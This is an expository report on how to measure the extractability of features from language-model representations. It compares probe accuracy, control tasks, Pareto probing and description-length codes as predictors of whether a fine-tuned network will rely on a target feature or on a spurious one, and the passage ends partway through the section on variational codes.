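# Measuring how easily a feature can be read from a network's representations: which measure best predicts whether the network will rely on it

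## What is measured and what it should predict

A neural network trained on labelled examples often has more than one way to get the labels right. If every photograph of a cow in a training set also shows grass, a network can score perfectly by detecting either cows or grass. Which one it detects can affect its answer when it is later shown a cow on a beach. Researchers would like to predict before training which feature a network will rely on, and a common idea is that it will be the one easiest to read from the network's internal activations. This ease can be measured in at least four ways: the accuracy of a small classifier trained on the activations, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels with that classifier's help (description length), the speed at which the classifier learns, and the marginal likelihood (Bayesian evidence). The four measures are related, but they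 do not always rank features in the same order.

### Two findings about BERT

Much of the work on this problem started from a conflict between two findings about BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence follows another, using 3.3 billion words of unlabelled English text. In fine-tuning, a user adds a small classifier on top and continues training the whole network on labelled examples of one task. Between the stages, BERT can be used to turn a sentence into vectors. The smaller version, BERT-base, has twelve layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers for every word or word piece. Such a vector of activations is called a *representation*.

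A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some feature of the input from a network's representation. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define it as a supervised model for finding the best mapping from activations to features, given constraints on the mapping's form. These constraints define the probe family, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with one hidden layer. The probed network normally stays frozen because, as *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) points out, it could otherwise rearrange its representations to suit the probing task.

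*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) probed BERT for sentence structure in this way. For the sentence "Mary pushed John", the probe receives only the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" and has to predict that Mary is the one who pushes. With BERT-base, the probe reached an F1 score of 93.6 on roles of this kind and 95.1 on grammatical relations between pairs of words (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). The same probe scored 74.9 and 80.1 on word vectors that carry no context, so a good part of the score, but not all of it, comes from what BERT adds to the identity of the words.

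The conflicting finding, which concerns behaviour, comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on the 392,702 training pairs of MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The fine-tuned model got 84% of MNLI's test pairs right. They then tested it on HANS, which they built so that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In the main word-overlap category, BERT was right 95% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis, but only 16% of the time when it did not (chance would give 50%). It got none of the simplest cases right, such as recognising that "the doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctors". These scores are roughly what a program would get by answering "entailment" whenever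 the words matched.

A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT, but a classifier built on BERT classifies sentence pairs as if only their vocabulary mattered. These two results are not about the same inputs, since Tenney and colleagues probed natural text and HANS consists of template sentences. But McCoy and colleagues have a more direct reason to think that the structure was available. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, the same architecture got essentially all of HANS right. It got subject-object swaps right even when the added pairs contained none, though it still failed on some other held-out constructions, such as passives.

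This behaviour still appears in recent experiments. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base again gives about 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the overlapping pairs without entailment, with a large spread of 9.8 points. Newer models score higher but still do poorly. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports baseline scores of 39.2% for a LLaMA model and 45.1% for a Qwen model across all of HANS's non-entailment cases. Both models were trained on only a small subset of MNLI, which may partly explain their low scores.

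In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a network would rely on a weaker feature when a stronger one is also extractable from its representations and also fits the training data. They proposed that reliance depends on how extractable the two features are relative to each other and on how often the training data contradict the weaker one, and they tested this by fine-tuning language models on artificial tasks.

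### The four groups of inputs

This report uses slightly renamed terms from the same paper. The *target feature* determines the label by definition. A *spurious feature* accompanies the target feature in most of the training data but does not determine the label. In the inference task, the target feature is entailment and the spurious feature is word overlap.

Two features that can each be present or absent divide inputs into four groups. For example, one feature pair in Lovering and colleagues' study is for the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The sentences below are invented to fit that pattern.

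| Group | Example | Correct label | Label from the spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | The teachers near the lawyer are singing. | grammatical | grammatical |
| Spurious only | The teachers near the lawyer is singing. | ungrammatical | grammatical |
| Target only | The teachers near the lawyers are singing. | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| Neither | The teachers near the lawyers is singing. | ungrammatical | ungrammatical |

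A training set of only "both" and "neither" sentences does not favour agreement over the singular noun, because either rule fits every label. An ordinary test set from the same source cannot distinguish the rules either. They give different answers only on inputs that have one feature without the other, and the standard test of reliance is the error rate on spurious-only inputs. This rate is nearly 100% for a network that follows the spurious feature and near zero for one that follows the target feature. HANS's word-overlap category consists of "both" and "spurious only" pairs, and BERT's error rate on the spurious-only pairs was 84%.

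A network can have zero error on spurious-only inputs and still depend on the spurious feature. Suppose that it answers "grammatical" only when the verb agrees *and* the noun before it is singular. It gets every spurious-only input right, and only target-only inputs would reveal the dependence. Target-only sentences are often hard to generate, and Lovering and colleagues left them out of their tests on English. A low spurious-only error in those tests shows that the spurious feature alone is no longer enough to make the network answer "grammatical", but not that the network ignores the feature. The error rates on "both" and "neither" inputs are also worth checking, if only to rule out a network that gives the same answer to everything.

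In training, spurious-only examples also serve as counterexamples that could teach a network to drop the spurious feature. The *counterexample rate* is their share of the training set. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The contradicting pairs make up 11% of the overlapping pairs but less than 0.1% of the whole training set. Of these 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a network could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

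### Presence, ease and use

People who argue about probes often mean different things by "the network encodes the feature", and three questions are easy to run together here.

One is whether the feature is present in the representation at all. This is a weak question if the probe can be arbitrarily powerful. Whether a verb agrees with its subject is a fact about the sentence, so a strong enough classifier with enough data could work it out from the raw text, without BERT. Processing the text can lose such information but never add any (the data processing inequality). Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call the resulting trap "decoding from the retina". An object's identity can be decoded from the retina, but that does not mean the retina recognizes objects. Presence in this sense separates features the network has kept from those it has discarded. As far as anyone can tell,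 BERT has kept both word overlap and sentence structure, so presence cannot explain why it relied on one of them.

Some features are easier than others for a classifier to learn from a representation. Lovering and colleagues compare detecting that the word "dog" occurs in a sentence with detecting that "dog" is the subject of "run". A probe may eventually learn to do both, but the first will surely be easier. This ease is called *extractability*, and all four measures are meant to quantify it. The measured value depends on the probe family and the number of examples the probe gets, so it describes the representation and the probe together. There is no obvious way to remove the probe's influence.

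A model *relies* on a feature when its output depends on that feature. A probe cannot show this, because it is a separate classifier that plays no part in producing the model's output. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) estimates decodability and use separately in a single language model. It uses a linear probe at each layer to estimate what is decodable, and applies the model's own output matrix to the same activations to estimate what the model uses. Decodability and use can differ a lot. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model scores a perfect 1.000 on one syntactic construction, while the model's own answers score 0.792. Both papers make these comparisons on a model as it stands. Forecasting reliance is harder, because fine-tuning will change the weights between the measurement and the behaviour.

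### What a forecast needs

A measure of how easily a feature can be read is meant to predict whether the network will rely on that feature after fine-tuning, so researchers have to compute it before fine-tuning. Probing the model afterwards only describes the result. The extractability scores in Lovering and colleagues' work are a borderline case, because they come from classifiers trained for each feature without freezing any parameters, which let the pre-trained network itself adapt to the feature. The scores are still computed before fine-tuning on the actual task, but they measure how fast the network can learn the feature from its pre-trained starting point, and this need not match how well a probe can read the feature from fixed vectors.

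The measure also has to rank the competing features. A high score for agreement is weak evidence that the network will rely on it if the singular noun scores even higher, so the relevant quantity is *relative extractability*, the target feature's score compared with the spurious feature's as a ratio or a difference. If the two features always occur together in the probing data, a probe trained to detect the target feature can score well by detecting the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues avoided this by training each classifier on two of the four groups, chosen so that only one feature varied. To score the spurious feature, they trained a classifier to tell spurious-only inputs from "neither" inputs, all of which lack the target feature. To score the target feature in English sentences, they trained one to tell spurious-only inputs from "both" inputs, all of which contain the spurious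 feature.

Finally, testing the prediction requires fine-tuning the network and measuring how much it relies on each feature. One possible measure is the spurious-only error at a single counterexample rate. Another is the *required counterexample rate*, the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model solves the task using the target feature, which Lovering and colleagues define as reaching an F-score above 0.99. If extractability predicts reliance, a network should need fewer counterexamples when the target feature is relatively easy to extract. Even a perfect correlation would not show that extractability causes the reliance, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge.

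Randomness in fine-tuning also limits how accurate any such forecast can be. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random initial weights of the top classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT, so any score computed on its frozen representations would be identical for all of them. Such a score can at best predict a tendency across runs, and an experiment that compares it with one fine-tuned model per feature partly measures random variation between runs.

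### The loss-data curve

Accuracy is the share of correct answers and doesn't reflect how confident the probe was, so most of the measures are based on the *loss*. A probe gives a probability to each possible label, and its loss on one example, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 for 0.9 and about 0.014 for 0.99. A confident mistake gives a much larger loss, such as 6.6 bits when the correct label was given a probability of 0.01. *Held-out loss* is the average loss over examples that the probe did not train on. For a feature that is present in half of the inputs, a probe that has learned nothing has a loss of 1 bit per label.

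Held-out loss depends on how many examples the probe had to learn from. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot one against the other and call the result the *loss-data curve*. With $\phi(x)$ for the representation of an input $x$, and $\hat p_{D_n}$ for the probe after training on a set $D_n$ of $n$ examples, the height of the curve at $n$ is

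$$L(n) = \mathbb{E}_{D_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log_2 \hat p_{D_n}\big(y \mid \phi(x)\big)\right].$$

The inner average is over new examples, and the outer one is over different training sets of the same size, which removes the effect of drawing a particular training set. Each point on the curve comes from a newly trained probe, so the horizontal axis shows the number of training examples, not training steps. Whitney and colleagues wanted to compare several representations for one task, but the same method can compare several features in one representation, with one curve per feature.

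In this invented example, two features are each present in half of the inputs. Feature A is a surface cue, such as a certain word. Feature B is a structural property, such as subject-verb agreement. The entries are held-out losses in bits per label.

| Examples the probe trained on | Feature A (surface cue) | Feature B (structural property) |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
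| 128 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| more than 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The probe learns to read A almost immediately, but then stops improving. It can barely read B with 64 examples and still reads it poorly with 256, but its loss on B falls below its loss on A before 512 examples and finishes at a sixth of it. If the probe is equally confident on every example and its confidence matches its accuracy, the final losses correspond to accuracies of about 98.4% for A and 99.8% for B.

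Feature A is easier to read with probes trained on 128 examples, but B is easier with probes trained on 1,024. A measure that sums the loss along the curve includes A's early lead, so which feature it ranks as easier depends on where the sum stops. It is also unclear which part of the curve matters for reliance. A network that learns A early in fine-tuning already gets most labels right, and the small remaining loss pushes it only weakly towards B, which favours the left side of the table. But in a long fine-tuning run with enough counterexamples, A keeps producing errors that only B can remove, so the right side seems to be the better predictor.

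## Probe accuracy and its dependence on the probe

Probe accuracy is the simplest of the four measures to compute. A researcher picks one layer of the frozen network, stores the vectors that it produces for labelled inputs, trains the probe on most of them and reports the share of the rest that it classifies correctly. A linear probe turns a representation $\phi(x)$ into label probabilities by

$$\hat p\big(y \mid \phi(x)\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\phi(x) + b\big)_y ,$$

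where $W$ has one row of weights per label, $b$ is a vector of constants, and softmax rescales the resulting scores so that they are positive and sum to 1.

In the invented example above, a probe trained on 1,024 examples is more accurate for feature B (the structural property) than for feature A (the surface cue), at 99.8% against 98.4%. With 128 examples the order reverses, and the same conversion from loss to accuracy gives about 76% for B and 97% for A. A study that trained its probes on all the labelled data and reported one accuracy per feature would show only B's lead.

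### Scores near the ceiling

B's lead is also very small. It amounts to 8 errors against 1 on 500 test inputs, which is weak evidence for a ranking. Differences this small are common in trained networks. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear-probe accuracies for 164 features of a language model at several points in its training. Before training, the median was 65.3% and no feature reached 99%. At every later checkpoint, between 145 and 148 features were at 99% or above, and the lowest was at 90.2%. The features at 99% or above differ by only a few tenths of a point, which is too little to rank them by.

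Accuracy can also stay flat while the representation is still changing. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published checkpoints, to tell sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Accuracy averaged about 95% across the layers by step 4,000 and hardly moved for the next 32,000 steps. He then added random noise to the test vectors and recorded how much it took to push each probe's accuracy below 60%. After fine-tuning on three text collections, the best probe accuracies were almost equal (74% to 75%), but the average noise level at which the probes failed was 5.63 for a collection of bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and 6.94 and 7.38 for the two collections of natural text. These averages are coarse because he tried only five noise levels, but they suggest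 that representations with equal probe accuracy can differ in how widely they separate the two classes.

Probe accuracy also doesn't show how much training data or how complex a probe was needed to reach it. A linear probe trained on a few hundred examples and a probe with two large hidden layers trained on a million examples may both reach 97%.

### What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, so it detects a feature only if a flat boundary separates the vectors with the feature from those without it. Subject-verb agreement can easily fail this test even when everything needed to compute it is in the representation. Suppose that one activation, $s$, is $+1$ for a singular subject and $-1$ for a plural one, and that another, $v$, does the same for the verb. The verb agrees when $s$ and $v$ have the same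 sign. A linear probe on these two activations can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they are equally common. A probe with two hidden units can compute

$$\max(0,\, s+v) + \max(0,\, -s-v) = |s+v| ,$$

which is 2 when the verb agrees and 0 when it doesn't. One can say that this probe found agreement in the representation. One can also say that the representation held only the two numbers and the probe worked out the agreement itself. Much of the argument about probes is over which of these descriptions is right.

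A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a feature is absent, because the network may encode the feature nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data with only two underlying variables, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the result to a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, and no worse than it did from a trained network of the same width. This is possible because some weighted sum of enough random nonlinear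 functions of the input will approximate almost any smooth target. Sentences vary in far more than two ways, so we can infer little about BERT's 768 activations from the width of 100. Still, being linear does not by itself make a probe on a wide layer weak.

A more flexible probe doesn't always score higher. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes across 72 settings on six language models, with 300 examples each. The score was AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. In the median setting, the linear probe beat a kernel classifier by 0.068 and a small neural network by 0.015. With so few examples, the flexible probes lost more by fitting noise than they gained by fitting any curved structure in the data.

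### Random labels

With plenty of examples the worry is the reverse, that a flexible probe learns the task from its own training data and would do about as well on almost any vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison they made a *control task*. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to the word wherever it occurred, so that if "dog" happened to draw "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define *selectivity* as

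$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

Their other task was to find each word's head, the word it grammatically depends on. In the control for this task, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe in the table extends the linear probe to pairs of words.

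| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical head, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large hidden-layer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but more than 21 points less selective. The 0.1 points may well come from the probe's greater capacity and not from ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy, whereas dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help. Constraining the probe reduced accuracy more on grammatical heads, where the hidden-layer probe was 3.3 points more accurate than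 the bilinear one. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about syntax.

A large probe can even do better on random labels than on real ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. This is probably because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has the same vector in both cases, while its random tag never changes. Voita and Titov replace accuracy with description length, which they found stable across ten probe settings.

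Control tasks are supposed to measure what the probe can do by itself, but the score also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scores 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from an untrained version of the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity can also be negative for a feature that the network does represent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this at every checkpoint for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. These features depend mostly on context, while the control task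 requires only word identity, which a probe can read more easily.

The design also has to change when the labels don't belong to individual words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a chain of reasoning steps. The obvious shortcut for such a probe is to use a state's position in the chain, so the paper's control gives each position a random label. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses no control, because none of its test words occur in the probe's training set and memorising labels therefore wouldn't help.

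Selectivity is of limited use for ranking two features in one network. If both features are present in half of the inputs and the probe is the same, the same random labels can serve as the control for both, and subtracting the same control score from both accuracies cannot change their order. Similarly, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the control scores barely change during training, so the selectivity curve of many tasks is just the accuracy curve shifted down. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes or between layers. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than its second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because probes on the first rely more on word identity.

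### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested this with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict parts of speech and supertags, 1,327 categories that record how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, accuracy with the untrained LSTM was within 3 points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags.

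When the probes were trained on only 1% of the sentences, the untrained LSTM scored below every trained model and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough data was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained network's activations and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To check this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and these probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one.

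Subtracting an untrained baseline can change how features rank, because the baseline differs from feature to feature, unlike a shared control task. It would lower the score of a surface cue such as feature A most, since a probe can probably detect a particular word in an untrained network as well. Subtracting the baseline is reasonable for measuring what pre-training added, but it looks like a mistake for predicting reliance, because fine-tuning can exploit a cue whether or not pre-training made it readable. For example, BERT relied on word overlap, which is presumably also easy to detect in an untrained network.

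### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding the probe back. They take probing to be an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a feature $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains afterwards, both in bits. The remaining uncertainty is unknown, but the expected held-out loss of any probe $q$ is an upper bound on it:

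$$L_q = H(T\mid R) + \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; H(T\mid R).$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H(T)-L_q$ cannot overstate the information in expectation. A probe with a lower loss therefore gives a better estimate, and deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. A probe can learn the task only if the information is in the vectors, so this definition does not distinguish a probe that learns the task from a representation that encodes it.

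They then follow the argument to an awkward conclusion. BERT almost certainly assigns different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence $S$ from its vectors. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions, to the step from sentence to vectors and to the step back. Therefore

$$I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)\big) = I(T;S),$$

and a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call the search for syntax in BERT's representations, defined in this way, "nonsensical".

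If a certain word occurs in half of the inputs and the verb agrees with its subject in half of them, a perfect probe would give both features a score of exactly 1 bit, so the scores could not predict which feature the network will rely on.

Real probes fall well short of extracting all the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate, kept the best, and compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Since BERT's vectors in principle determine the word, they should never contain less information than fastText's. Yet BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while the best probe on fastText left 0.29. The information had to be in BERT's vectors, but the probe could not learn to extract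 it from the available examples. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should define *ease of extraction* more rigorously. They warn against measuring it by counting a probe's layers, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. Their call for a better definition concedes a lot to people who preferred simple probes, since most of them wanted to measure ease of extraction.

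### The case for restricted probes, and its limits

If a weak probe reads a feature successfully, the representation must already encode it in an easily readable form, and a later layer could also read it with little computation. Linear probes are also quick to train and hard to mistake for a complete solution to the task. For some questions, the choice between linear and nonlinear probes may not matter much. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes after preliminary tests in which nonlinear ones scored higher but led to the same conclusions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that linear probes miss some structure and examines which nonlinear families are defensible. It argues that rotating, stretching or shifting the activation space should not change the family, since these transformations preserve the structure in the representation.

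But counting only the simplest probes can favour a representation that holds no knowledge of language. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) penalised linear probes for the nuclear norm of their weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly measures its size. When only the simplest probes count, the best representation for predicting parts of speech is a *one-hot* vector, which has a separate position for each word in the vocabulary and encodes nothing else. Knowing the word is enough for most of the task (a table of each English word's tags gets 86% right), and no vector makes the word easier to read. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity.

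They propose plotting accuracy against complexity instead of choosing one probe. They train many probes on each representation and keep the *Pareto-optimal* ones, those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it, the *Pareto hypervolume*, gives a single score once complexity has an upper limit. They advise against reporting the score without the frontier. To compare different kinds of probe, they also measure complexity without looking at the weights, by shuffling the training labels and recording how many the probe memorises.

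The results look much more sensible with this second measure of complexity and a harder task, recovering a sentence's whole grammatical tree. In English, BERT's hypervolume is 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Marathi, with only about 3,000 training words, is an exception (0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText). So part of the trouble with simple probes came from tasks that hardly needed context.

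The same plot could compare features, with one frontier for each feature in a single representation. Two frontiers may cross, for example if the simplest probe can read feature A almost fully and feature B overtakes it only when the probe has more capacity. Neither feature is then easier to read overall, so anyone forecasting which one the network will rely on has to specify a level of probe complexity. Pimentel and colleagues stress that the choice of complexity measure is also open. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues go further in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), calling the association between linear probes and ease of extraction spurious. They choose the probe for each representation by its Bayesian evidence.

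### A probe that resembles the reader

Ivanova and colleagues criticise Pareto probing for looking for one preferred kind of probe when researchers probe for different reasons. They think the choice of probe should depend on the purpose. Researchers can use the strongest probe available to find out whether a feature is present in any form. They should use a probe that resembles later parts of the system to find out whether those parts can use the feature. Many neuroscientists use only linear decoders for this second reason, because they consider a weighted sum a fair approximation of how one brain region reads information from another. Ivanova and colleagues warn that the approximation can fail. Neurons carry out nonlinear computations in their dendrites, and most steps between layers in a language network are also nonlinear.

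If someone freezes BERT and trains only an added classifier, a linear probe on the classifier's input is equivalent to the classifier, provided both are trained the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the layers below the classifier, so there is no fixed representation to read. For example, if the network starts with separate activations for the number of the subject and of the verb, a linear probe stays at 75% accuracy on agreement, but fine-tuning might build the two units needed to read agreement linearly with modest changes to an earlier layer.

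As long as fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ only by a small amount $\delta$, a first-order approximation gives

$$f(x;\theta+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\delta ,$$

where $f$ is the network's output score. The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, so the best frozen imitation of fine-tuning would still be a linear classifier. Its inputs, though, would be the gradients of the output with respect to every weight, about 110 million numbers for BERT-base, and not the 768 activations of a layer. This defence of linear probes therefore doesn't support the kind that people normally train, and it holds only while the weights stay close to where they started.

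The unfrozen classifiers that Lovering and colleagues used for their extractability scores avoid this approximation. One could go further and begin the actual fine-tuning. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts a model's final performance from the first 100 steps of a fine-tuning run, using less than 5% of the full run's compute, and finds little benefit in going beyond 100 steps. It forecasts performance on the task, not reliance on a feature, but one could test the model on spurious-only inputs after such a short run. By then, however, the model may have learned the quick feature but not the slow one. With features like A and B, a short run would probably show the network relying on A without indicating whether it will later switch to B.

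## Description length: online and variational codes

Unlike accuracy, description length also reflects the effort a probe needs to reach its score. To measure it, researchers imagine a sender who must transmit a feature's labels to a receiver. Both have the representations of $n$ inputs, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender can ignore the representations and send each label in $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is the *uniform code*, which uses 1 bit per label for a feature that is either present or absent.

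If the sender and receiver have the same trained probe, the sender can use its predictions to send the labels in fewer bits. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely messages and long ones to unlikely messages, so a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the probe's loss on that example. The length of the message is the probe's total loss, plus at most one bit for rounding, so a better predictor gives a shorter message. Nobody builds the code, because only its length matters.

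The receiver cannot train the probe because it has no labels. The sender could transmit the weights first, but this takes a lot of bits. A linear probe that detects one feature in BERT-base has 768 weights and a constant, which take 24,608 bits at the usual 32 bits each. That is 24 times the length of the uniform code for 1,024 labels. For a network with a million weights, Blier and Ollivier (2018) estimate in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the weights take about 200 times as many bits as the uniform code for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The online and variational codes both get the probe to the receiver in far fewer bits.

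### The online code

In the online (or prequential) code, the receiver trains her own copy of the probe on the labels she has already received, so the sender never transmits the weights. The two agree in advance on the probe family, the training procedure, the random seed, and the points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ at which the blocks of labels end.

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
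2. Both train a probe on these labels. They have the same data and the same seed, so they get the same weights.
3. The sender encodes the next block with this probe, and the receiver decodes it with her copy.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the third step until no labels are left.

With $\hat p_{t_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

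$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 \hat p_{t_i}\big(y_j\mid \phi(x_j)\big).$$

If the examples come in random order, the average code length per label in a block is $L(t_i)$, the height of the loss-data curve where the previous block ended.

Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the endpoint each time until they reach 100%, so they train ten probes. The tenth learns from half of the data and encodes the other half. The code does not use a probe trained on all the data, the kind whose accuracy an ordinary study would report.

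The blocks in the running example end at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 labels, and the losses come from the earlier table.

| Labels in the block | Probe trained on | Feature A (surface cue), bits | Feature B (structural property), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | nothing (uniform code) | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 64 × 0.40 = 25.6 | 64 × 0.95 = 60.8 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 128 × 0.20 = 25.6 | 128 × 0.80 = 102.4 |
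| 257–512 | 256 | 256 × 0.15 = 38.4 | 256 × 0.40 = 102.4 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 512 × 0.12 = 61.4 | 512 × 0.05 = 25.6 |
| Total | | 215 | 355 |

The uniform code takes 1,024 bits. Feature A now ranks as easier to read because its code is 140 bits shorter than B's, although a probe trained on all 1,024 examples is more accurate on B. B's code is 176 bits longer than A's over the earlier blocks and 36 bits shorter in the last one. More labels would add to B's savings, so the ranking also depends on the size of the dataset.

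Voita and Titov report *compression*, the uniform code length divided by the measured one. Compression is 4.8 for A and 2.9 for B. Blier and Ollivier report the inverse, so lower is better in their tables. Either ratio can mislead when a feature is rare. If a feature is present in only 5% of inputs, a probe that has learned nothing except this percentage needs 0.29 bits per label, which gives a compression of 3.5. A fair comparison between features needs either balanced labels or a baseline that accounts for how often each label occurs.

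### The variational code

In the variational code, the sender does transmit the probe, but only as precisely as necessary. If rounding a weight hardly changes the predictions, there is no point in spending 32 bits on it. The sender and the receiver first agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights. The sender then looks for a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. The length is

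$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\beta\,\|\,\alpha\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_\theta\big(y_j\mid\phi(x_j)\big)\right].$$

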